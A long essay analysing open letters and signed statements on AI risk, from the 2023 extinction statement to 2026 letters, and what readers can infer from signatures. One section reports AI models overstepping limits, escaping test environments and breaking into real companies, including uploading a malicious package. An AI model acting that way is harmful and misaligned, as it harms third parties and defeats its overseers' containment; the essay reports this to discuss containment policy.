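Even this rule doesn't guarantee that the public will understand her. When Relman was looking for signers, two well-known scientists hesitated. They didn't object to the text, but they worried that people would read it as endorsing the leak theory and that this would feed racism against Asian people. Relman and his colleagues added a paragraph praising the Chinese doctors and scientists who had raised the alarm early. That may have helped against the racism, but it didn't show that a signer might think a leak unlikely. They could have made that clear by writing,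 "We differ about which explanation is more probable."

Refusing to sign can also mislead people. Bloom told Zimmer, Gorman and Mueller (2021) that he normally speaks in public only when he has a new result he is confident about, and that he still wasn't confident about where the virus came from. But he had noticed people taking his silence as agreement that it definitely came from animals. If people will misread a scientist whether or not she signs, she may as well sign a text that says what she thinks. Relman told critics to look at the letter and show him where it argues for a leak, which would have been hard to do. Most of the pause letter signers whom Struckman and Kupiec quote couldn't have used the same defense against a critic who thought they expected an apocalypse.

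### Callard's objection to petitions

Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks philosophers shouldn't sign petitions or open letters even when they believe every word. In 2019 she refused to sign a petition against silencing philosophers for their views on sex and gender, and explained in the New York Times that she doesn't sign petitions. In a passage quoted in The Faculty Lounge's *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (2019), she says that petitions and open letters are distinctive because they give an argument and then list people who endorse its conclusion. She objects to the list because it is also meant to persuade readers. "Our job is to persuade by argument, not by wielding influence," she wrote, and Piippo's *Philosophers Reason, and Reject Belief Imposition* (2019) quotes the line with approval.

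She considers the reply that the signatories may be experts. She says that curious people do seek out experts, but to ask them questions, which is only possible with experts individually. In the extract at UO Matters (2019), she writes that facing an "arsenal of experts" is "about as conducive to conversation as a firing squad".

Baeza-Yates's case shows how serious the objection is. He signed because famous people were signing, and his name then helped persuade others of an argument he considered bad. Anyone who counted him as one more expert in its favour would have been mistaken, and studying the argument would not have revealed the mistake.

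Several people have criticised Callard. A Chicago colleague wrote in *Philosopher* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) that he understood her position but thought she was wrong. A commenter at UO Matters said that people sign petitions to draw attention to an argument, which is roughly what Kwon told the students. A writer for The Outline complained that petitions have too little influence, nearly the opposite of Callard's complaint. On this view, which Winfield would probably share, signers can only ask the state nicely, with nothing to back up the request.

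Sometimes the names themselves are a good reason to believe something, though none of these replies shows this. Suppose you think there's an even chance that your car's brakes are unsafe. A mechanic would say "unsafe" 80 per cent of the time if they were, and 20 per cent if they weren't. If one mechanic tells you they're unsafe, you should be 80 per cent sure. If three mechanics examine the car separately and all agree they're unsafe, you should be about 98 per cent sure, even if you don't understand their explanations. It would be foolish to ignore their agreement and wait for an argument.

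But this works because the mechanics looked separately and you heard from everyone who looked. If a garage owner asked thirty mechanics and showed you only three who said "unsafe", you would learn very little, because he could find three such mechanics about 96 per cent of the time even if the brakes were fine. An open letter is like the garage owner's list, because organisers print the names of the people who agreed but not of those who refused. Relman told Stanford Magazine that he had got many yeses, two maybes and almost no noes. That makes the eighteen names in *Science* more impressive, but people who read only the letter wouldn't have known how few had refused.

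A single name can also be informative because of what that person knows. Relman wanted Baric on the letter because some people alleged that the virus had been made with techniques Baric had helped develop. Few people were better placed to rule out a laboratory origin, and he signed a letter saying that it was still viable. Callard might call this wielding influence, but a reader who knew no virology would have learned something from Baric's signature that she couldn't have worked out from the argument alone. She could rely on it because, as far as we know, he believed what he signed.

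## How minimal wording lets people with different views sign

Baric could believe what he signed partly because Relman and his colleagues called both explanations of the pandemic viable without saying which was more likely. The Center for AI Safety left out even more in its 2023 statement on extinction risk. Its one sentence gives no probability, date, cause or remedy, and people who disagreed about all four signed it. Organisers often choose minimal wording, short and general, so that people with different views can all sign, and a few small words then determine what they commit to.

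### The 22 words

The sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". People who use these words normally assume that there is such a risk. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and it still seems to be granted when somebody denies the sentence or turns it into a question. Suppose a landlord says, "Fixing the leak in the roof should be a priority." A tenant who answers, "No, fixing the leak shouldn't be a priority," disagrees about the priority but still talks as though the roof leaks. So does her flatmate if he asks, "Should fixing the leak be a priority?" To dispute the leak itself, she has to challenge the landlord's assumption directly, for example by asking "What leak?" or saying that the roof doesn't leak.

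The same test works on the 2023 sentence. Someone who says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority sounds as if she thinks the risk exists but cares more about other things. The Center could have avoided the presupposition by writing that governments should find out whether AI could cause human extinction. Someone who was fairly sure that AI could not cause extinction could have signed that.

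The word "other" also presupposes that extinction from AI is a societal-scale risk, since the statement describes pandemics and nuclear war as "other societal-scale risks."

The rest of the sentence is much looser. With "should be", the Center makes a recommendation, but it doesn't specify who should act or how much they should spend. "A global priority" ranks the risk only roughly, because a priority needn't be the top one and the world already has many. The United Nations, for example, has 17 Sustainable Development Goals with 169 targets. "Alongside" puts AI on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't imply that it is equally likely to kill people or would kill as many.

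Schneier grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war but denied that it poses a risk of extinction, so he accepted the sentence's comparison and rejected its presupposition. Saying "no" to the sentence wouldn't have expressed this view, because it would have suggested that AI should not get as much effort as pandemics. Like the tenant, he needed to ask, "What risk of extinction?", which people can't easily do when they are deciding whether to sign something.

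The comparison also helps explain his mistake. A pandemic can kill millions without endangering the species, so someone skimming the list could assume the subject is disasters of about that size. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that AI's risks don't have to be existential to be "societal scale", and gave the example of social media, which he thinks frays society and harms young people's mental health.

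Even the presupposition is weak in one respect, because the word "risk" sets no minimum probability. A fire warden manages the risk of fire in an office that will almost certainly never burn down. In that sense, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 accepts that there is a risk. But people who say "there's a risk" usually mean a chance worth worrying about, and Schneier presumably meant this when he denied that there was a risk.

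The words "from AI" are vague too. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) called the similar phrase "risks from AI" ambiguous, but thought it implied a rogue system acting on its own. They were more worried about people who use AI negligently or maliciously. A biologist who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could count that as extinction from AI, and sign alongside a computer scientist who has never thought about viruses.

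### Two credences, one belief

Suppose Asha puts the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at 20 per cent, and Ben puts it at 0.1 per cent. Multiplying each probability by the roughly 8 billion people alive gives 1.6 billion expected deaths on Asha's view and 8 million on Ben's. Neither thinks that this many people will actually die, because extinction would kill everyone, but these figures let them compare an unlikely catastrophe with more ordinary dangers. Even Ben's 8 million is more people than malaria has killed in the past ten years.

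So Ben and Asha can both sincerely believe that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics, though Asha thinks she has a much stronger reason. The probabilities they assign to extinction differ by a factor of 200, yet each might be 95 per cent sure that the recommendation is right.

Martin, the engineer who thought there was a one in ten chance that the bridge had a cracked beam, could accept his letter but not believe it, because it stated flatly that the beam was cracked. Ben's credence is a hundred times lower than Martin's, but he can believe the sentence he signs because it is about what the world should work on. Finding that signers had very different reasons wouldn't prove that any of them merely accepted the text. To show that, we would need someone like Carol, a civil servant who thinks the whole subject is nonsense but uses the sentence as a premise in her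 planning because her minister has adopted it.

The real signers gave different reasons. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, explained his in NPR's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*. He said we don't know how to tell AI systems accurately what we want. A robot rewarded for every inch it gets off the ground, in the hope that it will learn to jump, may fetch a ladder and climb. Self-driving cars and weapons could follow their instructions just as literally. He also cited harms that have already happened, such as false arrests of Black people after facial recognition errors, and said research on harms "both short-term and long-term" had fallen behind.

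The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and still hoped that "we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion". Neither man gave a probability, but nothing they said suggests they doubted the sentence.

Someone with a credence as low as Ben's could reasonably believe the sentence, but could also reasonably reject it. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance gives 800,000 expected deaths, but the same multiplication would make a priority of almost anything that might conceivably kill everybody. Many sensible people won't plan around tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. Ben would also want to know whether spending money would lower the risk.

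### How little a text can contain

A person can sign a text sincerely if her own position entails it, meaning that the text must be true if she is right. Asha's and Ben's positions both entail that the chance of extinction is at least 0.1 per cent. If Dev, who puts the chance at 3 per cent, joins them, all three can sign "The chance is at least 0.1 per cent." Ben couldn't sincerely sign "at least 1 per cent", because his position doesn't entail it.

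In principle, the strongest text that Asha, Ben and Dev could all sign is "Either Asha is right about everything, or Ben is, or Dev is", because anything else that all three positions entail follows from it. Nobody would publish that, though. The weakest is a sentence such as "AI will cause human extinction or it won't", which anyone could sign but which gives readers no information. Organisers choose a text somewhere in between.

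Drafters needn't choose the strongest text that people would agree to. If all of the first 350 signatories had privately put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, the Center could still have published the same 22 words. The signatories might also have agreed on policies that the sentence leaves out. Roose reported that Sam Altman already supported requiring companies to get a government licence to build the largest AI models, and that a week earlier he and two colleagues had proposed an international AI safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The sentence contains neither idea. Readers can't infer from it that the signatories agreed on nothing more.

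People don't always sign statements that follow from their views. A doctor may refuse to sign "Some vaccines have side effects", which she knows is true, because she can guess how the organisers want to use it. Schneier also shows that people who read a statement quickly sometimes sign it even though it doesn't follow from their views.

### Why Hendrycks wanted one sentence

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them. He thought that listing perhaps 30 policy interventions would have diluted the message. He also told Fortune that a long statement can bury its core message and that "people might object to small details".

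Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 90 per cent of experts accept each of 30 interventions, and that an expert's view of one is independent of her views of the others. Only about 4 per cent of experts could then sign the whole list. In practice, experts who accept one intervention are more likely to accept others, so the true figure would be higher, but a long list would still lose many people who agree with most of it.

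Getting people to sign took more than short wording. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks said the main obstacle was asking people in the right order. Some would sign before any of their friends had, some needed two or three friends to sign first, and some needed seven. He worked through them in that order over a month or so. He thinks the plan would have failed completely if he had emailed everybody at once.

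Suppose that, of twelve people, three will sign alone, four will sign once three others have, and five will sign once seven others have. If Hendrycks asks the three first, then the four, then the five, all twelve sign. If he asks everyone at once and they must answer before seeing who else has signed, only three do. The wording and everyone's opinions of AI are the same in both cases.

Hendrycks didn't explain why some people needed seven friends. They may have believed the sentence but feared ridicule, had doubts but trusted their friends' judgement, or just not liked being left out.

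Meyer thought the lack of detail was also "no doubt a big draw" for executives like Altman, because they could play up the power of their technology without agreeing to anything that might restrict them later. Hendrycks explained the missing policies differently, saying he hoped the statement would inspire people to think of some. Meyer gave no evidence about what the executives were thinking, and Altman's public support for licences counts somewhat against his suspicion. But he was right that signing committed them to very little. The same was true for everyone else who signed, including the academics.

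### Sunstein, Rawls and agreement without shared reasons

In his 1995 article "Incompletely Theorized Agreements", the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree about a particular case, so long as nobody insists on settling the principles first. Three legislators might vote to protect a rare frog, one because God made it, another because it might yield a medicine, and a third because she thinks animals have rights. The law they pass can forbid draining the pond without including any of these reasons. Sunstein thought that leaving the reasons out saved time and let people respect one another's deepest commitments.

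He noticed that, conversely, people can also agree on an abstract principle but not on what it means in practice. Americans who all support racial equality may disagree bitterly about affirmative action. The 2023 statement is mostly this kind of agreement. The signatories agree on a general aim but leave open their reasons for it and what anyone should do about it. Unlike the three legislators' vote, which requires a farmer to leave his pond alone, the statement didn't require anyone to do anything differently.

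Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in a 2021 article, "Bridging the gap". They were concerned about the split between researchers who study the harms of present AI systems and those who study long-term dangers, so they proposed that the two camps work together on selected policies while keeping their different outlooks. For example, someone worried about fake videos in the next election and someone worried about how a badly informed public will handle far more powerful AI in 2040 could both support rules that protect people's ability to tell what is true.

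Stix and Maas wanted the camps to look for practical measures they could share. The Center did nearly the opposite by choosing extinction, the subject on which the camps disagreed most, and proposing no measures. It brought together people who disagreed about how AI might cause extinction and how to prevent it, but it did little to win over people who thought the subject was a distraction.

The philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement, which he called an "overlapping consensus", most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked how citizens with different religions and moral philosophies could support the same basic principles of justice. In an overlapping consensus, each citizen supports the principles on moral grounds found in her own outlook. A Christian may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he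 thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with relations between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Where they tolerated each other only because neither side could win, the tolerance would end as soon as one side became strong enough.

Sunstein's legislators needn't have thought about their principles at all, and their agreement may end once the frog is no longer at issue. Rawls's citizens have moral reasons that would keep them committed even if their own side came to power. Rawls meant his idea for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a one-sentence statement would be a stretch. But we can still use his test and ask whether a signatory would stand by the sentence if backing it became inconvenient. Asha and Ben would, unless they changed their minds about the risk, but an executive who signed only because regulation was popular in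 2023 might not.

In October 2025, the blogger Zvi proposed something like this test in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He had been happy to sign the 2023 statement, which he called "a very good sentence". He thought many people had since become much worse on AI risk, and that it would be interesting to ask the same signatories to reaffirm it.

### How urgent, and how would it happen?

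The loose phrase "a global priority" also made the statement easier to attack. Lazar and colleagues took global priorities to be humanity's most important and most urgent problems. They thought that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They doubted that extinction from AI was equally pressing. They also objected that the industry leaders who had signed would gain power from the rules they were proposing, and compared them to people who sell fire and also want to be the firefighters.

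A defender of the statement can reply that extinction is different because nobody recovers from it. A later government can undo an unfair law or break up a monopoly, though that won't help people the law has already harmed.

She can also reply that urgency depends on how long the preparations take, as well as on when the danger arrives. If an asteroid will hit the Earth in 30 years and it takes 25 years to build a way to deflect it, the work has to start within five. If it takes only two years, the work can start much later. So someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away may still consider the risk urgent if she also thinks it will take decades to learn how to control such AI.

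Lazar and his colleagues accept part of this. They want to apply the precautionary principle and take "concrete steps where we can" against risks that haven't yet materialised. But they think the extreme risks shouldn't dominate the discussion, and they ask why anyone would trust us to handle the dangers of future AI if we neglect those of the present. That is a fair question, and the asteroid example leaves it open. Still, much of the remaining dispute is over the meaning of "priority", which the Center never specified. If a priority has to be among the world's most urgent problems, Ben probably shouldn't have signed, but if it only has to be something that governments take seriously and fund, he should have, and perhaps the three critics could have too.

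Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, disputed the presupposition instead. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He listed bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentration of power as real risks. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who considers talk of doom a distraction from harms such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers. He also agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's point about moral panics over new technology, such as the past fear that elevators would cause brain fever.

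The Center didn't say in the sentence how AI could cause extinction, and would probably have lost signatures if it had. Someone who fears engineered viruses may not believe in runaway machines, and so wouldn't sign a text about them. The defender can add that people sometimes know a danger is real without knowing what form it will take. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure she will lose without being able to predict the winning moves.

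But the chess example assumes a game against a stronger player who wants to win. Ng could reasonably ask why an AI system would be playing against us at all. Niekum's robot with the ladder partly answers this, because it does the wrong thing without trying to beat anyone, but it only scratches a wall, and the example doesn't show how such a mistake could lead to human extinction. Andreessen's argument isn't conclusive either. False alarms about elevators are a reason to check an alarm carefully before believing it, but they don't show that this one is false.

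Ng seems to have seen this. Because he respected Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" and arranged to talk to people who might be able to explain the risk. Even Agnes Callard might have approved of treating Hinton's and Bengio's names as a reason to ask questions.

His letter also shows that the list of signatories is a poor guide to who believes in the risk. Ng and Schneier wrote almost the same thing about extinction within about a week or two of each other, even though Schneier had signed the statement and Ng was publicly disagreeing with it.

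### "Prohibition" in the October 2025 statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published another short text. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agreed that it would be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The Institute defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Zvi, who signed, counted 32,214 signatories when he wrote about it. They included Hinton, Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

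This statement is more specific than the one from 2023 because it calls for a particular government action, a prohibition. But the signatories didn't all understand that word the same way. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes Russell as denying that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Zvi took it to mean that, under anything like present conditions, nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, while work on ordinary AI continues.

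Russell's reading makes sense if one compares the prohibition to drug approval. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, and people seldom call this a ban on drugs. But drug regulators don't also require strong public support for each new drug. A government could satisfy every safety requirement Russell might want and still be unable to lift this prohibition because it lacked that support.

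Critics thought the statement would stop much more. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had also worked there, called it counterproductive and silly. He argued that any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it worldwide would take a global body with dangerous powers. The news site SiliconANGLE reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) that the signatories wanted to suspend work on artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that can do *many* tasks better than humans, a much lower bar than essentially all tasks.

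Ball's objection goes against the logic of minimal wording. Anyone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence must also think nobody should build it before it is safe, so adding the conditions should have let more people sign. But Ball said he would have stayed silent if the text had just been "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the conditions because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under them. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had imagined that the organisers added the conditions as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball.

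Ball may have objected to "ever" as well, as Zvi suspects, but his reaction is understandable. "Not until it is safe" sounds like a rule, so people start asking who decides what is safe. They can let "we should never do this" pass because it sounds like a statement of values. A logically weaker text can therefore be harder to agree to if it contains more that readers can imagine someone enforcing.

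Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that people can rightly call for a rule before working out how to apply it, just as campaigners could demand an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to apply. He has a point, since an inspector can count the children in a factory but would struggle to tell which of two research projects will lead to superintelligence. This difficulty is a reason to doubt the policy, but not to doubt that its supporters want it.

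Kokotajlo said he signed because he considered the text basically common sense, though he acknowledged that it wasn't a detailed policy. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have written a different statement, but according to Zvi, Soares signed because he didn't want to make too much of small differences. Such signers apparently share a fairly strong wish not to have superintelligence soon, but hadn't agreed on what the law should say.

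### Three demands in October 2026

A year later, scientists put out a text that was longer and much more practical. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) is a response to incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The signatories make three recommendations:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt much stronger containment, and at first should keep such models disconnected from the internet by default, which engineers call airgapping.
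2. Governments and experts should help to set up an international body that writes standards for giving these models more access safely, and that keeps track of containment failures.
3. Organisations must report such failures to this body, which should eventually make them public.

One copy of the letter lists 420 signatories. dpa-AFX reported 463 from 34 countries, and by 19 October InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, put the number at 499. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with many computer security specialists.

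The signatories say the incidents can be understood either as evidence that we need AI alignment, the research that tries to make models behave as people intend, or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". InfoCom describes a case that shows why both readings are tempting. One of Anthropic's testing partners had left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude models broke into three real companies. In one instance, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. A security engineer may focus on the mistaken internet connection, while an alignment researcher may focus more on what the model did with it.

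The engineer could think talk of extinction is silly, and the alignment researcher could put the chance of it at 20 per cent, but both can support airgapping. Neither has to mention their view on extinction, because the letter doesn't use the word. This letter is therefore much closer to what Sunstein, and Stix and Maas, had in mind.

It isn't entirely neutral between them, however. The signatories write that they believe both better alignment and stronger containment "are required". An engineer who wants the models off the internet but thinks alignment research is a waste of money couldn't sincerely sign that. The signatories also predict, with no "may" or "could", that unless practices change immediately such incidents will continue and future ones will be "far more damaging". Someone who thinks the next incident will probably be minor therefore has a reason not to sign, whereas in 2023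 a signatory could leave open almost everything about the future.

The three demands further reduce the number of experts who can sign. A scientist might want to disconnect the models but doubt that an international body would do any good. Another might support the body but think that publishing every failure would help criminals. If nine in ten experts supported each demand, and their opinions on the three were independent, about 73 per cent could support all of them. That is far more than Hendrycks would have got with 30 interventions, and people can see whether a company does what the text demands.

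Yann LeCun signed neither the 2023 statement nor this letter. According to The Standard's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risks from AI. This is close to one of the letter's two explanations, and it would be a good reason to support stronger containment. His absence doesn't show that he would leave the models connected. He may object to the international body or to what the signatories write about alignment, or he may not want his name next to theirs.

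## What a reader may infer from a signed statement

A reader can usually infer from a signed statement only that every signer backs the text. She usually can't safely conclude that they all believe it, or that they agree on how likely the danger is, how it would come about and what to do. Nor can she usually conclude that most experts are on their side, or that the experts who didn't sign disagree. LeCun's missing name, for instance, is hard to interpret.

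### Backing a text and believing it

The Center for AI Safety verified the signatures on its 2023 statement, so readers have good reason to think the people listed chose to sign. But organisers don't always print a name as the signer gave it. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" used his real name when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from AI company staff. In a remark that thezvi quotes, he says the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

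People can also sign a statement without much enthusiasm for it. One signatory of the 2023 pause letter hadn't read all of it, and another, Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line. A reader can safely infer only that signatories were willing, on the day they signed, to let the organisers count them as supporters.

A reader can reasonably infer that any one signer of a short statement believes it, but not that every signer does. If each of 350 signers is 99 per cent likely to believe the statement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them believe it is only about 3 per cent. An estimate of 99 per cent is generous for a long letter, or for claims outside the signer's own subject.

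### Why a weak sentence doesn't show weak opinions

The British philosopher Paul Grice explained how people infer more from a remark than its words strictly mean. He thought that people in conversation expect one another to be as informative as the occasion requires. If a mother asks her son whether he has done his homework and he says, "I've done some of it," she concludes that he hasn't done it all, because he would have said so if he had.

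People apply the same rule to warnings. A patient asks his surgeon about an operation, and she tells him, "There is a risk of death." He concludes that she doesn't expect him to die, because if she did, she would have said something much stronger. But if he reads the same sentence on a consent form that the hospital's lawyers wrote and she signed, he can't tell whether she puts his chance of dying at one in a thousand or one in five, because she didn't choose the words.

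Grice's rule lets a reader infer that a speaker doesn't believe a stronger claim only if the speaker could have made that claim. Someone presented with an open letter can only sign or decline. A researcher who thought extinction nearly certain could sign the 2023 sentence, but she couldn't add her estimate to it. So a sceptic can't infer from the phrase "a global priority" that the signatories didn't expect a catastrophe.

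The organisers chose the words partly to attract signatures. In thezvi's opinion, the 2026 letter is on the "Pareto frontier" of what a letter can say and who would then sign it, meaning that any stronger text would have lost signatures. If he is right, a weak text mainly shows whose signatures the organisers were afraid of losing. Grice's rule would mislead a reader about thezvi himself, who endorsed the letter but wrote that he would go somewhat further, especially by being explicit about the threat to human existence.

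A weak sentence is slightly more informative in a consensus report than in a signed statement, since every panel member could have asked for a stronger one. But it may show only how far the most cautious member was willing to go.

A reader can therefore infer very little from the 2023 signatures about how likely each signer thinks extinction is, beyond the small minimum probability that the word "risk" requires. The reader can infer even less about how the signers think extinction would happen or which laws they want, because the Center left both subjects out of the statement.

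### An invented population of 1,000 experts

An invented example shows how much a statement's wording can affect who signs it. Of 1,000 experts, 200 have a high credence in extinction from AI, 300 a middling one and 500 a low one. One organiser sends them all a minimal text like the 2023 sentence, and 60 per cent of the high group, 40 per cent of the middling group and 10 per cent of the low group sign it. Another organiser sends them all a strong text, which says that AI will probably cause extinction unless governments stop its development, and 40 per cent of the high group, 5 per cent of the middling group and none of the low group sign it.

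| | High | Middling | Low | Total names | Share from the high group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signers of the minimal text | 120 | 120 | 50 | 290 | 41% |
| Signers of the strong text | 80 | 15 | 0 | 95 | 84% |

A reader who wants to know what a particular signer thinks learns more from the strong text, with 95 names, than from the minimal text, with 290, though a newspaper would find the longer list more impressive. Before seeing any list, she should think there is a 20 per cent chance that a given expert is in the high group. If she finds the expert's name on the minimal text, she should raise this to 41 per cent, and if she finds it on the strong text, to 84 per cent.

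The strong text is a poor guide to the field's views, though, because 120 of the 200 experts with a high credence didn't sign it. Some may have thought "probably" went a little too far, or disliked the part about governments.

A reader also can't infer the field's opinions from the number of signatures. Suppose instead that 100 experts have a high credence, 400 a middling one and 500 a low one, and that they sign the minimal text at rates of 60, 45 and 10 per cent. The list again has 290 names (60, 180 and 50), but now only 21 per cent of them come from the high group. A reader couldn't tell from the list that this group is half as large as before. To tell, they would need to know how likely each group was to sign, which organisers don't publish and probably don't know.

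The 710 people who didn't sign the minimal text are also a mixed group. In both versions of the example, 260 of them (37 per cent) have a middling or high credence, so it would be a mistake to count all 710 as unworried.

### How many signed, and out of how many

A list of names can't show that most experts agree unless the reader also knows how many experts there are. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, according to its *FAQ*. Even if all 350 people who first signed the extinction statement had been in that group, they would have made up less than 2 per cent of it.

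For "Pacing the Frontier", thezvi passes on some rough shares that Andrew Trask worked out on the evening of 28 July 2026:

| Company | Employees | Share who signed | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 9.8% | 546 |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 3.3% | 350 |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 1.9% | 199 |
| All three | 26,259 | 4% | 1,095 |

Trask took employee numbers from LinkedIn and counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. LinkedIn totals depend on people updating their profiles, and they include sales staff and lawyers as well as researchers. The Google figure looks especially unreliable, because the employee number seems to be DeepMind's alone, while a search for "Google" would also find signers from the rest of the company. Thezvi adds that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 per cent of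 the biggest names signed.

If the signatures are genuine, these shares are minimums. At least about one in ten Anthropic employees was willing to back the letter. Most Anthropic employees may have agreed with it, but the list can't show that. Anthropic told Gold that it was glad to see "broad agreement across the field". That may well be true, but readers would need evidence about the other 96 per cent.

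The differences between the companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's share is five times Google's, but its staff may be no more likely to agree with the letter. Suppose half the employees at each company agree with it. If one in five of those employees signs at Anthropic, where the chief executive has also signed, and one in 26 signs at Google, which has taken no position, the result would be the shares in the table.

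Under the same assumptions, a reader who hasn't seen the list of signatories should put the chance that a given Anthropic employee agrees with the letter at 50 per cent. If the employee's name isn't on the list, the chance drops only to about 44 per cent, because most people who agree with the letter didn't sign it. For a Google employee, it drops to 49 per cent.

Even for well-known people, a missing signature doesn't reliably indicate disagreement. In naming prominent OpenAI signers, thezvi doesn't mention Sam Altman, but Altman said in a podcast that same week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Dean Ball refused to sign the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which he called counterproductive. He has since joined OpenAI, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier" nine months after that statement, so his earlier refusal didn't mean he opposed all such statements.

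A missing name is better evidence when the organisers definitely asked the person and she had time to answer. The Center for AI Safety noted in its 2023 press release that Meta's leaders had not signed, apparently treating their absence as informative. It would be informative if they had declined a request to sign, and more so if they had explained why.

### Headlines and the Center's press release

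The New York Times headline about the 2023 statement, which said industry leaders were warning that AI poses a "risk of extinction", was close to the text. The statement takes that risk for granted, so the headline only made explicit what the signers had agreed to presuppose. Newspapers have often been blamed for exaggerating the statement, starting with Schneier's post. Readers of the headline could, however, wrongly assume that all the signers thought the risk was large.

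The Center for AI Safety went further than the statement in the headline of its press release. The words "on Scale with Nuclear War" compare the sizes of two risks that the statement only lists together. A signer might think nuclear war is ten times as likely as AI to kill everyone and still want governments to work on both.

The Center also wrote that the coalition was "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can establish that prominent people back a sentence about the risk, but ranking it among the most important problems requires evidence of how likely it is and what can be done about it, and the signers gave no evidence on either. In the next line, the Center claimed that the statement affirmed growing public sentiment, and cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Some of them could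 have been thinking of mass unemployment or dictatorship rather than extinction.

Three years later, CNN ran Gold's report under a headline saying that employees were "calling for a slowdown in AI development". Gold wrote in her first sentence that they had urged the US government to slow AI down, but in her second she quoted their actual request, which was for help with tools for pacing development if necessary. Ball, who signed, had not called for a slowdown. He explained that he didn't know whether or when one would be needed, only that there had to be a plan for it.

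Supporters of the letter overread it too. thezvi complains that opponents ignore the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down, but he also writes that the letter shows "unmistakably" that many employees of the big AI companies are terrified of what might happen next. Their comments suggest that some are, though others clearly are not, such as the Meta data scientist who expects things to turn out well. Nobody can tell how the hundreds who signed without commenting feel.

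*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a more modest use of the 2023 signatures. It points out that many of the experts who signed are independent of the AI industry, and concludes that people should take their warnings seriously. That seems right, since experts with nothing to sell are unlikely to sign for profit, and even Andrew Ng, who disagreed with the statement, thought the names on it were a reason to listen. But the names don't support a stronger conclusion, because the organisers listed only the people who agreed to sign.

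### Asking experts in a survey

Surveys are a better guide to what most experts think, because the organisers decide whom to ask. AI Impacts writes individually to every author it can find from the six venues it covers, whatever their opinions. In 2023 it described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part, so researchers without strong feelings about extinction had a reason to answer. Only 5 per cent of those who answered at least one question dropped out before the end. People invited to sign an open letter see its text first, and those who disagree with it leave without their views being recorded.

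AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but asked the questions in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main figures. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, down from 15 per cent the year before. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. In one question, it asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

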